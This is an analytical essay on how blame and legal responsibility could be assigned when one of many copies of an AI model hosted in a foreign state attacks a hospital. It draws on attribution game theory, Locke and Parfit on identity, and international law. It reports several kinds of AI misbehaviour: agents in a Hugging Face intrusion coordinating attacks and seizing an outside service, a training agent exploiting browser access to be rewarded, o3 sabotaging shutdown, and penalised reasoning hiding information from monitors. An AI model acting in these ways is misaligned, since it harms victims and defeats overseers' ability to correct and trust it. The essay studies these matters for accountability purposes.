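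### When to blame anyone at all

The hospital's government may have to decide whether to accuse the tenant before it can resolve these doubts. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, modelled such decisions as a game between an attacker and a victim. The attacker is either vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, or not. Blame may fail to hurt an attacker because the attack cannot be traced convincingly, or because the victim has no suitable way to respond. A victim that does not know which kind of attacker it faces should blame it only if the probability v that it is vulnerable exceeds a threshold:

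v* = (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

Here g is what the victim gains by blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is the cost of blaming one that is not vulnerable, and n is the cost of doing nothing. If g is 2, C is 6 and n is 1, the victim should be at least 62.5 percent sure that the attacker is vulnerable before blaming it. If public anger raises n to 3, the threshold drops to 37.5 percent. Patients' anger could therefore push the hospital's government to accuse the tenant on evidence that would otherwise be too weak.

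When suspects are easy to frame, this model predicts that a victim who believes the false evidence may blame an innocent party, which may then strike back. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a third party, or even an accident, can end a peace between two sides in this way. A victim who knows how easy framing is will probably be less confident about who attacked, and will tolerate more attacks. The model leaves out victims who blame someone they know to be innocent, as a government might be tempted to do if it wanted the tenant shut down for other reasons.

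In one of their examples, Hamas plays a role similar to that of a host state. In 2008, Islamic Jihad fired rockets at Israel from Gaza, which Hamas governed, and Israel announced that it would hold Hamas accountable for any attack from there. Their model predicts that Hamas would restrain the other group if it stood to lose more from blame than it gained from the attacks, and Edwards and colleagues report that it usually did so. A similar threat against a state hosting a copy of an AI model would avoid the need to identify which copy attacked. But Israel could tell that the rockets came from Gaza, whereas an attack by a copy with the same weights in a third country could lead to the punishment of a host that had restrained its own copy.

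The model by Baliga and colleagues has several possible attackers and one defender, which sees an imperfect signal of who attacked. The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty party and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only if the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is one quarter, it must be more than 75 percent sure.

Suspicion is divided among the suspects. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack at less risk. Defenders have badly misjudged whom to suspect. In 1998, the United States attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq, with which it was close to conflict, and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

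Baliga and colleagues also worked out that, other things being equal, an attacker prefers to pose as suspects who are aggressive, easy to imitate, easy to detect and easy to identify. A signal that points to an easily identified suspect is usually right, so the defender is more likely to believe it when it is forged. A tenant whose model has a distinctive and well-documented fingerprint could therefore attract more attempts to frame it, even though the fingerprint might seem to protect it from false accusations.

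Better evidence can even weaken deterrence. In one of their examples, the United States initially relies on signs that an attack came from North Korean servers, and North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. Then American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they find in a quarter of its attacks. When the code is missing, the United States has more reason to think the alarm was false, so it retaliates less often. North Korea responds by attacking a third of the time.

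Something similar could happen if the host state required the tenant's runs to sign their traffic. An unsigned attack would then look less like the tenant's work, even if it came from one of the tenant's runs that had bypassed the gateway.

Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the defender cannot tell who carried them out. In another example, Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but mistakes a third of them for Saudi ones. It is then never sure enough to retaliate against either country, and both attack whenever they can. A fingerprint might have the same effect if it revealed more attacks by the tenant's model but did not distinguish the tenant from outside copies. In their earlier essay *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when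 it is not.

In the model, if 400 copies are equally suspect, each has a 0.25 percent chance of being the culprit, far below the 75 percent that the defender needs to retaliate. Punishing all of them would be worse, because with y still at one quarter, the defender would gain 100 in total and lose 399 for the innocent copies, a net loss of 299. So it would punish none of them, and any copy with something to gain would attack.

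However, several assumptions behind that answer do not hold for copies. Baliga and colleagues give each attacker its own level of aggressiveness, and evidence against one makes the others look less guilty. Copies share their dispositions, so proof that one run chose to attack would help clear the others of that attack while giving the host more reason to fear what they might do next. The model also assumes a fixed list of suspects and at most one attacker at a time. But a tenant can start new runs during the investigation, and about 700 runs took part in the Hugging Face attack.

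An attacker in their model also does not care whether another attacker suffers retaliation. Runs that share a goal might care a great deal, and one of them might accept being shut down if the rest could carry on. Edwards and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by modeling only one attacker. This fits a tenant that acts as a unit, but it cannot represent a dispute over which of the tenant's copies acted.

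Both models also rely on punishment that hurts the attacker. In the model by Edwards and colleagues, a run that loses nothing it values when it is ended counts as not vulnerable, and an attacker that is not vulnerable always attacks, however good the victim's evidence is.

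## Whether responsibility can rest on one copy when all share weights

Suppose the hospital's investigators prove from complete records that one of the 1,200 runs locked the patient files. The host state ends that run and considers the matter closed. The hospital's government objects that the other runs have the same weights and would probably have done the same if given the same task. The two governments may agree on every fact in the records and still disagree about who is responsible, because "responsible" has several meanings.

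### Four meanings of "responsible"

In a human criminal these meanings usually go together. A burglar broke the window, has a tendency to burgle, deserves blame, and is the person whom the police should stop and the owner should sue. Among copies of a model they come apart:

| Meaning | What it involves in the hospital case | Do copies with the same weights share it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Having caused the act | Sending the commands that locked the files | No, unless several runs contributed |
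| Having the disposition behind it | Tending to attack when given such a task in such a setting | Mostly, though instructions and memory can change it |
| Deserving blame | Understanding the act, being able to refuse, and still being the same agent | Disputed |
| Being the right target for prevention or compensation | Being the party whose restriction would prevent attacks, or whose money could pay for the damage | Often for prevention; for compensation, only if they share funds |

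*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, also separates evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it acted, and responsibility for future prevention from blame and legal liability. Lemieux and Abouzeid call the agents deviant rather than criminal because they think crime implies an intent that these systems lack. In their view, an artificial agent can be accountable as the source of an action without being morally responsible for it. If that is right, no copy deserves blame, and the host state only has to decide which copies to stop. Anyone who thinks AI agents can deserve blame also has to decide which copies deserve it.

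### Blaming the run

The attacking run received the task, reasoned about it and sent the commands, and the other 1,199 did not. Runs that share weights can also act differently. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, some runs did not join in even after hours on the message board.

John Locke's theory of personal identity, which he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, supports placing responsibility on one copy. Locke called "person" a forensic term, used to assign actions and the credit or blame for them. On the usual reading, you are the person who did something yesterday if you remember doing it, whatever has happened to your body since. In Locke's example, a prince's consciousness moves into a cobbler's body, and the resulting person answers only for what the prince did. The theory suits copies of a model because they have no fixed body, and only the copy that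 carried out the intrusion has it in its context.

But a run can lose its memory easily. Resets erased some agents' memory of parts of what they had done in the Hugging Face attack, and a run that deleted its notes after a crime would no longer be the culprit by Locke's test. Locke thought that human courts could still punish a man who forgets a crime he committed while drunk, because they can prove the act and he cannot prove that he has forgotten it. A run's records, however, might prove that it has forgotten.

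Memories can also spread between runs, since a run that reads another's transcript might later treat the other's actions as its own. Locke saw that a mind might seem to remember doing what someone else had done, and trusted in God's goodness to prevent it. Investigators would have to use logs to establish which run sent the command, and use memory only to decide whether a run still deserves blame.

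### When someone duplicates the run after the act

Suppose that an hour after the attack, someone makes two copies of the attacking run with its whole context, and the original ends. The copies, Left and Right, both remember locking the files, so by Locke's test each is the attacker. Left and Right would then be the same agent, which is hard to accept once they are doing different work on different servers.

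Derek Parfit considered a human version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and both people wake up with his memories and character. He cannot be identical to both, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity matters in such a case, rather than identity. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of memories, intentions and traits, and he would have it with both people. David Lewis had argued in *Survival and Identity* (1976) that two people were present all along and shared one body until the operation.

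On either view, Left and Right both inherit whatever blame the attacker deserved, so a run cannot escape blame by duplicating itself. The amount of punishment is harder to settle. Fining both in full would punish one attack twice, but splitting one fine among the successors would let a run shrink each share by making a hundred copies. As compensation, the hospital should recover its losses once, from whichever run has the money. To prevent further attacks, the host has to stop both runs, since both have the hospital's passwords.

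Parfit also thought that psychological connections come in degrees, and that people might deserve less blame for a past act as their connections to it weaken. In one of his examples, a 90-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at age 20, and may no longer deserve punishment. If Left spends a month translating manuals and loses most of its earlier context while Right keeps planning intrusions, Left would deserve less blame than Right.

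A new run started from the same weights gets its character from those weights, not from the instance that carried out the attack, so it is more like that instance's sibling than its successor. Parfit's argument therefore gives little reason to blame the new run.

### Blaming the weights

The hospital's government could reply that the attacking run differed from the others mainly in the task it was given. OpenAI's figures partly support this. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Whether a run took part depended heavily on whether it had received a task it could not complete.

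Training had also strengthened this tendency. In one training task, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular update time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and was rewarded. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research prototype. Every copy of the resulting weights has whatever tendencies those rewards produced.

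Having a disposition is different from acting on it. In *Moral Luck* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines a man who leads a quiet life in Argentina but would have become a concentration camp officer if he had not left Germany in 1930. His luck may be undeserved, but nobody can charge him with crimes he did not commit. Likewise, a copy that has spent the year translating manuals cannot be charged with another copy's hostile operation, even if both have the same disposition.

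The disposition also depends on the scaffold and instructions, as OpenAI's tests showed. Blaming the weights would mean blaming the copy doing translation for something it would do only if given a different task and instructions. It makes more sense to treat the weights as a hazard and withdraw them without blaming every copy, as a manufacturer recalls a faulty batch of brakes.

### Blaming the group

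Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right. Part of their argument relies on a puzzle about voting. Suppose three coordinating runs agree to attack the hospital only if it can pay a ransom and its backups are weak:

| Run | Can the hospital pay? | Are its backups weak? | Should we attack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
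| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the runs vote on each of the two conditions and follow the results, the group attacks even though two of its three members think it should not. A group needs some procedure like this to keep its decisions consistent, and the procedure may produce a decision that most members disagree with. Blaming each run only for its own judgment would then miss part of what happened.

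List and Pettit consider a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and has enough control to choose between them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faced such a choice, but it is doubtful that they had enough control as a group. They had coordinators but no procedure that bound everyone, and most seem to have joined for their own scores.

There is some evidence that the agents shared a purpose. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) repeats the independent investigation's suggestion that a drive to serve the collective may be one reason agents kept probing Hugging Face after they had the answers. It also notes that some of the individual misbehaviour was not very serious and that the combination did the damage. If so, adding up the blame for each run would give a total smaller than the attack seems to deserve.

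Blaming the group could also implicate runs that took no part in the attack. Similar behaviour is especially easy to mistake for a joint decision among copies. A hundred copies given the same task may all attack without having agreed on anything, just as a hundred identical thermostats switch on at the same temperature. Investigators would need messages or shared plans to show that the runs acted together.

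### Blaming the people behind the system

A company can foresee harm, pay for it and retrain the model better than any run can. Nobody directed the attack on Hugging Face, but Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that people built the environment, granted the access and set the tasks. They borrow a scheme from criminology in which handlers control a potential offender, guardians protect the target and place managers control the setting. In the hospital case, the security staff are the guardians and whoever rents out the tenant's servers is a place manager. The main difficulty with this position is that the tenant has no handler. If its weights are public, the developer may have released them years ago and cannot recall them.

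Some people worry that blaming an AI agent would let a company hide behind it. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, answers that legal responsibility is a human construction, so the law can hold both the agent and the company responsible. Waltermann bases this on the bold claim that there is no "real" agency for the law to match, but the practical conclusion does not depend on that claim, since courts already hold employers liable alongside their employees. The law could therefore choose different candidates from the four for different purposes, such as making a developer pay for the hospital's losses while still letting the host state shut down the run.

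### The twins and the model family

Courts have dealt with human suspects whom the physical evidence could not tell apart. On 25 January 2009, three masked men slid down a rope into KaDeWe, a Berlin department store, and stole jewellery and watches worth $6.5 million, leaving behind a rubber glove with traces of sweat. ABC News' *Did These Twins Commit the Perfect Crime?* (2009) reports that DNA in the sweat led police to identical twins, Hassan and Abbas O., but that the methods German courts accepted could not link it to only one of them. The court concluded that "at least one of the brothers took part in the crime", but could not determine which. Police released both men five weeks after their arrest, according to The Local's *KaDeWe heist suspects released because of twin DNA* (2009), and the case did not go to trial.

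If at least one twin took part and no evidence favours either, each was at least 50 percent likely to have been there. That is far too low for a conviction, but it is about 600 times the probability for one run among 1,200. Copies are also technically harder to tell apart than twins. Vice's *why identical twins are a nightmare for the legal system* reports that newer methods can find tiny genetic differences between twins, but there are no such differences to find between copies with identical weights.

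A court with a different purpose may accept the same uncertainty. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian case in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was a child's father, and neither would admit paternity. The court ordered both to pay child support. If the tenant keeps common funds, the host state could make the tenant pay for the hospital's losses without identifying the run responsible. Taking money from runs with separate funds would be harder to justify, because most of them would be paying for damage they had not caused.

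OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion had a different purpose. By 23 July, three days after it made the link, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving the research prototype's model family and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped training and running the prototype and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down a checkpoint (a version of the weights saved during training) that it had missed. It moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

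OpenAI shut down one of the two models involved, along with its derivatives, a month before the independent investigators published their count of the runs. The shutdown covered copies whether or not they had attacked anyone. OpenAI does not explain why it included derivatives, but the decision makes sense if it regarded the weights as the hazard. It does not list the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, among those it shut down. It was already selling that model with safeguards, so it may have thought the danger came from the weights and the setting together.

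### Why a host may stop every copy but not punish every copy

Punishment is for a past act, so it is unjust to punish anyone who did not commit it. Punishing all 1,200 runs for what one did would wrong the other 1,199, if runs can be wronged. Prevention depends on what each run is likely to do next, and because the copies share weights, evidence about one is evidence about all of them. In the KaDeWe case, by contrast, proof that Hassan was a burglar would not have shown that his twin Abbas was one.

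Suppose each of the tenant's 1,200 runs has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of receiving a task that could lead it to attack, and that a run given such a task attacks 90 percent of the time. The host should expect about 1.08 attacks a month. Ending the guilty run lowers this to about 1.079, while suspending all the runs lowers it to zero.

The law already restricts people who have done nothing wrong, or whose guilt no court has established. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, cite quarantine, involuntary commitment and pre-trial detention. They conclude that US law could allow a mandatory off-switch in almost every case relevant to safety, even for future AI systems that counted as persons with a right to continued existence, a status they do not claim for current models. Their conclusion assumes that the switch suspends the system, stores its weights and state,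 and comes with regular reviews. Deletion would be much harder to justify because it is irreversible.

If a shutdown is really prevention, the host should keep each run's weights and memory, which are also evidence, and restart the copies once someone has removed the danger. It should use a milder measure if one would work. If new instructions made attacks a hundred times less likely, as OpenAI's did in its tests, the tenant's expected rate would drop to about one attack in eight years with no runs suspended. But a tenant that controls its own scaffold could remove the instructions, so the host might have to suspend the runs until it could enforce the instructions.

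One objection is that we do not lock people up merely for having a dangerous character, partly because we rarely know what a person would do and partly because we owe people the chance to choose well. Tests on copies can reduce the uncertainty about what a run would do. If runs are persons, we still owe them the chance to choose well, which is a reason to require strong evidence and keep any suspension short. If they are not persons, a mistaken shutdown mainly harms whoever depends on their work.

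### Would punishing one copy deter the others?

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel and colleagues, centers on how to penalize the right AI agent. It distinguishes thin identity, which connects an agent's actions to a human who may be liable for them, from thick identity. Thick identity sorts AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that acted.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough, and compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Walmart may be liable if it encouraged the killings or could easily have prevented them. But often it could not have known about them in advance, while the employee could have chosen not to kill. An AI agent is similarly in the best position to control its own actions. Arbel and colleagues do not assume that the agent feels fear or pain, only that it pursues goals and changes its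 behaviour when an action would make those goals harder to achieve.

An example with two imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, explains thick identity. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, blaming Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty all her money before a court can take it. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Courts therefore need to know how the twins' goals are related, and they cannot infer this from identical genes or, for copies of an AI model, identical weights.

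A simple formula shows what this means for copies. Suppose a run expects to gain G from an attack. There is a probability p that the host will punish some run, and a probability q that it then picks the right one. The penalty takes away S from the run that receives it, and the attacker gives weight c to another run's loss, from 0 for indifference to 1 for full concern. The attack is not worth it if:

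p × S × (q + (1 − q) × c) > G

Suppose an attack gains the attacker G = 100, the host detects it with probability p = 1/2, and the penalty is S = 300. If the attacker cares only about itself and the host always identifies the right run, the expected loss is 150, which is enough to deter it. If the host instead picks at random from 1,200 runs, the expected loss drops to about 0.13. If the attacker cares about every run as much as itself, the expected loss is 150 whichever run the host picks.

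Full concern for other copies tends to make S smaller, even though it might seem to solve the identification problem. If the runs' only goal is a shared one, and another run can take over the work, the population loses almost nothing when one run is ended. Such a population would respond only to the loss of something it needs as a whole, such as its money or servers.

The weight c resembles an idea in *Eigenism* (2026), which describes an AI agent that values others' wellbeing in proportion to how connected they are to it. Nobody has measured c for a population like the tenant, but Arbel and colleagues cite indirect evidence. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said the machine held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues take this as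 a sign that some models extend their self-concern to copies. The evidence is weak because the prompt may instead have worked by making the situation sound more dramatic.

*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reports that Douglas and colleagues found that how an AI system's identity is framed can influence its behaviour. Editing a few lines of an instance's instructions might therefore make it easier or harder to deter.

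Punishing one copy can deter the others only if they know about it, so someone would have to put that information in each new run's context or train it into the weights. Each run must also expect the host to identify it if it offends, and must have something to lose. A run loses little by being shut down a few hours before its task would have ended.

If the host retrains the weights to make attacks less likely, it is changing the copies' disposition instead of deterring them. That could work on every copy at once, but it can also backfire, because a penalty that depends on detection may teach the copies to hide what they do. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

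### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose making AI agents easier to punish by giving them property. Their algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that AI agents run and people own. It can hold assets, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owners must disclose who they are. They would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could reach their other assets in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding.

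One AI manager receives the company's private key and can issue limited permissions to other agents. It might let one inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. A bank or shop checks each signed request against a public registry and does not need to know how many agents are involved or whether today's agent is the same as yesterday's. The company is bound by whatever its agents sign within their permissions and cannot defend itself by blaming one of them.

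This clearly helps with thin identity, because each signature leads to a company and each company to an owner. The argument that it also solves thick identity is more ambitious:

1. Any agent with lasting goals needs resources, above all computing power, without which it cannot run.
2. If AI agents can legally hold resources only through A-corps, they will want to protect the ones they control.
3. A manager that gives broad powers to an agent with different goals may lose everything, so it will share them only with agents whose goals match its own.
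4. Companies whose managers choose badly will run out of money, and those that survive will tend to have coherent goals.

A fine would then fall on a group of agents with a common purpose, without anyone having to count them or examine their goals. Shared goals, not shared weights, would determine which agents belong to the group. A run that wants users to get help, whoever provides it, could safely share its key with an exact copy, but a run that wants to be the one who helps could not, because its copy would want that role for itself.

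The third and fourth steps are plausible for ordinary business, where mistakes cost money and companies have time to learn. They are less convincing for rare and serious crimes, since a badly run company could attack a hospital before it went bankrupt. Competition also rewards coherence whether or not a company obeys the law. A company whose agents all agreed on extortion would survive as long as extortion paid. If it owned $50,000 and expected a ransom of $2 million, losing everything would be a minor risk unless the law could hold its owners responsible.

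On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Each company would have to pay for harm its agents cause out of its own assets. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib welcome that rule in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), but object that the bill includes no registry, keys or disclosure of owners. A victim would have to find out which company's agents caused the harm before the rule could help.

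### A tenant that registers nothing

The hospital would have the same problem with a tenant that never registered. The tenant has no human owner to enter in the registry, and an intruder has no reason to sign its commands. Under the A-corp scheme, an action legally counts as a company's only if it bears the company's certificate. That rule works well for contracts, where the other side can refuse an unsigned offer, but the hospital never agreed to deal with its attacker. Arbel and colleagues recognise that voluntary registration cannot protect strangers, so they want the law to require AI agents that act in public to register, and businesses to check their credentials.

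Arbel and colleagues would also rely on the scarcity of computing power. They compare weights in a folder to DNA in a test tube, because weights can do nothing until someone runs them. Sellers would have a reason to refuse computing power to an unregistered copy, because they could not enforce a contract with it. This could slow down a copy that had just escaped with no money, but the tenant already has money and pays for its servers, and it needs only one seller that does not check registration. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that some sellers would prefer not to look closely, and that international coordination would be slow. Agents can also steal computing power, as those in the Hugging Face attack did when they took over an outside service.

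The host state has the most leverage because the tenant's machines are on its territory. It could make registration a condition of staying and put each of the twelve servers under a separate A-corp with enough money to pay for serious damage. It would also need a rule making each company liable for whatever its server does, signed or unsigned. Investigators would then need to identify only the server, which takes about 3.6 bits of information instead of the 10.2 needed to identify a run. The companies would still need human owners. If nobody volunteered, the host could own them itself, but then the hospital's government would be accusing the attacker's owner.

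## Bringing the accusation to a host state

The hospital's government can accuse the host state in two ways. It can argue that the attack was legally the host's own act, which usually requires evidence about the particular run. Or it can argue that the host failed to stop harm coming from its territory, which may not require knowing which copy was responsible. Both arguments rely on rules developed for human attackers. Digital Journal's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), an AFP report on the OpenAI case, describes legal responsibility for an AI that acts on its own as an untested question.

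### When the attack counts as the host's own act

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as customary law, which binds states without one. Under Article 4, a state answers for its organs, such as its ministries and armed forces. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The Commission's commentary, *State responsibility* (International Law Commission, 2001), cites the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible even if the officers had acted against orders, because they had acted under cover of their official status and used means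 that came with it.

Toleration alone does not make the tenant an organ of its host, but a host might let the tenant stay in return for some of the runs doing official work, such as managing the tax ministry's network. If one of those runs attacked the hospital through the ministry's systems, the hospital's government could rely on the same reasoning as in the Caire case. Under this rule, the accuser has to know which run it was, because the reasoning would not cover an attack by a run that did only private translation work.

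Article 8 covers people outside the government who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The state must have directed or controlled the specific operation. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that heavy American subsidies to the contras, a dependent rebel force in Nicaragua, and even general control over them, did not make all the rebels' acts acts of the United States. A host state that only lets a tenant rent servers has done far less than the United States did. To attribute the attack to the host state, the hospital's government would need something like a transcript in which an official tells a run to attack.

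It is also unclear whether Article 8 applies to AI agents at all, since it refers to a "person or group of persons". *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) argues that autonomy makes no difference to either article, because neither depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act. This is convincing for Article 4, which concerns the organ that deploys the system, but less so for Article 8. The Commission explains that "person or group of persons" includes groups without legal personality, but it was thinking of groups of individuals. The uncertainty matters little if an official ordered the attack, because giving the order would itself be an act of the state.

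Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for conduct afterwards if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Iranian authorities endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the ICJ held that this turned it into an act of Iran. Verbal approval is not normally enough, so a host could defend its tenant in public without adopting the attack. But if it kept the hospital's files locked to gain leverage in a trade dispute, it would probably have adopted at least that part of the attack, whether or not anyone had identified the copy that locked them.

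A host state might own the tenant's companies if no private owner came forward, but ownership alone would not be enough to attribute the attack to the state either. According to the International Law Commission, international law generally treats a company as separate from the state, even if the state founded or owns it. Exceptions include companies that exercise public powers and cases where the state uses its ownership to achieve a particular result. The hospital's government would still have to show that the host had used the company for the attack.

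### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

A state can also break the law by failing to act. The main precedent is the ICJ's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and sailors died. Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's help, and produced a witness who said he had seen ships being loaded with mines. The Court replied that such a serious charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". It concluded that nobody knew who had laid the mines.

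Albania lost anyway. The Court held that every state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights, and that Albania must have known about the minefield. Control of the territory did not by itself prove that Albania knew, but a state in that position may have to explain what happened and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Because the victim has no access to the territory, it may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

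Two kinds of evidence persuaded the Court. First, Albania had watched the channel closely, even firing at passing ships, yet it neither protested nor investigated after the mines were discovered. Second, laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest was only 500 metres from the coast. To test whether lookouts would have noticed, the Court's experts sent an unlit motor ship past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers clearly saw and heard it. Albania had almost two hours between the sighting of the British ships and the first explosion, but gave no warning.

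Something similar could work for the hospital. If the host monitors traffic at the tenant's gateway, experts could replay the attack through the gateway and see whether the alarms go off. If the alarms reliably detected the replay, that would be good evidence that the host had received a warning on the night of the attack. If the first alarm came at 03:00 and the last command at 04:10, the host had seventy minutes to act.

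*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (Schmitt, 2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats this duty of due diligence as binding online in its rules 6 and 7. But the manual expresses only the opinions of the experts who wrote it, and governments disagree about whether the duty is binding. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of national positions kept by a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, lists twelve states that endorse a binding duty, including France, Germany, Japan and Australia. It lists Israel, New Zealand, Canada and the United Kingdom among the states that describe due diligence as a voluntary norm. The UK, which won the Corfu Channel case, holds that there is not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule for cyberspace.

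Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, describe a patchwork of protective duties in international law and object to treating this as a choice between one general rule and no obligation at all. The hospital's government might therefore have a claim even against a host state that rejects a general cyber rule, but it would have to find a particular duty that applies.

Where the duty applies, the accuser avoids much of the problem of identical copies because it doesn't have to identify which copy was responsible. It has to show that the attack came from or through the host's territory, violated the accuser's rights and did serious harm, and that the host knew or should have known and failed to take reasonable steps. Austria's published example is close to the hospital case. A criminal group encrypts a foreign ministry's files for ransom. The victim traces the activity to another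 state but cannot attribute the attack to that state, which refuses to investigate. Austria regards the refusal as a breach.

The duty can apply even if someone has framed the tenant. Norway considers it irrelevant whether the attacker is physically in the country or uses its servers remotely, and the Netherlands may ask another state to shut down servers whoever is behind the attack. If a copy abroad attacked the hospital through a hacked machine in the host's data centre, the host would still have to deal with that machine, but it would have no reason to punish its tenant.

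The main weakness of this route is that the host may have known about the tenant for years without knowing that one of its runs was about to attack a hospital. Notice from the hospital's government removes that excuse only for what happens next, such as further ransom demands or a second attack. To hold the host responsible for the first attack, the accuser must show that the host knew earlier or should have known. New Zealand thinks that any binding duty should require actual knowledge, which would give hosts a reason not to look. Norway's test also covers what a state would have learned in the normal course of events. Neither government thinks that states must monitor all activity on their networks.

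Even a host that knows about the attack has to do only what is reasonable with its means. The African Union emphasises that developing countries may lack money and technical expertise. A poor host that cannot tell 1,200 runs apart might satisfy the duty by calling in foreign experts or by cutting the tenant's outgoing traffic. The duty therefore shifts much of the problem of telling copies apart to the host, which has better access to the evidence.

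An article in Just Security, an online law journal, makes the broader claim that states arguably owe this kind of care whenever they allow AI agents to be developed or deployed on their territory. On that view, the host state might be at fault for admitting a tenant without any means of identifying or stopping its runs, even if it had no warning of this attack.

### Argentina's offer to companies run by AI

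No state is known to host a tenant, but Argentina has proposed something like an invitation. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that President Javier Milei promoted unregulated AI, low taxes and a new "non-human corporation", in which human shareholders would be optional, in a *Financial Times* article on 4 June 2026. This is the bill for AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues criticised.

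The draft relies on people more than the name suggests. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes the most autonomous form of company it proposes, which resembles an organisation run by rules on a blockchain. Even this form needs a human legal representative to sign where the law requires a person, a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is formed, and a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's company registry, said in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that media coverage exaggerated the bill and that AI was not yet a legal subject in the country.

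Such a company would therefore not fully be a tenant, because there would be someone to sue or arrest. It could still become an early form of hosting if the promoter's role ended in practice once the company was running. Milei argues that a legal category would make such entities easier to regulate, since regulators would have a named structure to deal with. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing a clearly accountable person creates a gap that company law is meant to prevent.

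After a cyberattack, an official file on the company would make it harder for Argentina to deny knowing that the agents were there, which would help a foreign victim argue that Argentina had breached its duty of due diligence. But registering a company does not make its acts the state's, and the file would not show which of the company's runs had carried out the attack. The proposal was still a bill on 27 September, when experts interviewed for ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void.

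### Three levels of attribution and a tenant with no commander

Two related papers from October 2026 propose rules for AI systems that states deploy themselves. Malik and colleagues turn their three questions about such systems into levels of attribution, each with its own test:

- Technical attribution requires forensic evidence that a system under the state's effective control carried out the operation. Several independent clues should point to the same state.
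- Operational attribution requires a record that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system.
- Command attribution requires that the commander who authorised it knew, or should have known, what kind of acts it would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent unlawful ones.

The levels describe incomplete evidence well. For Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, Malik and colleagues judge the technical evidence strong, but no public record shows who authorised its deployment. For Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure, the technical evidence is weaker and the chain of command is undocumented.

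A tenant fails all three tests for a different reason. Investigators might trace every command to a server in the host's data centre, but the tenant would not be under the host's effective control. There would be no deployment record because nobody deployed it. The closest equivalent would be the host's decision to let the tenant stay, which would not concern an attack.

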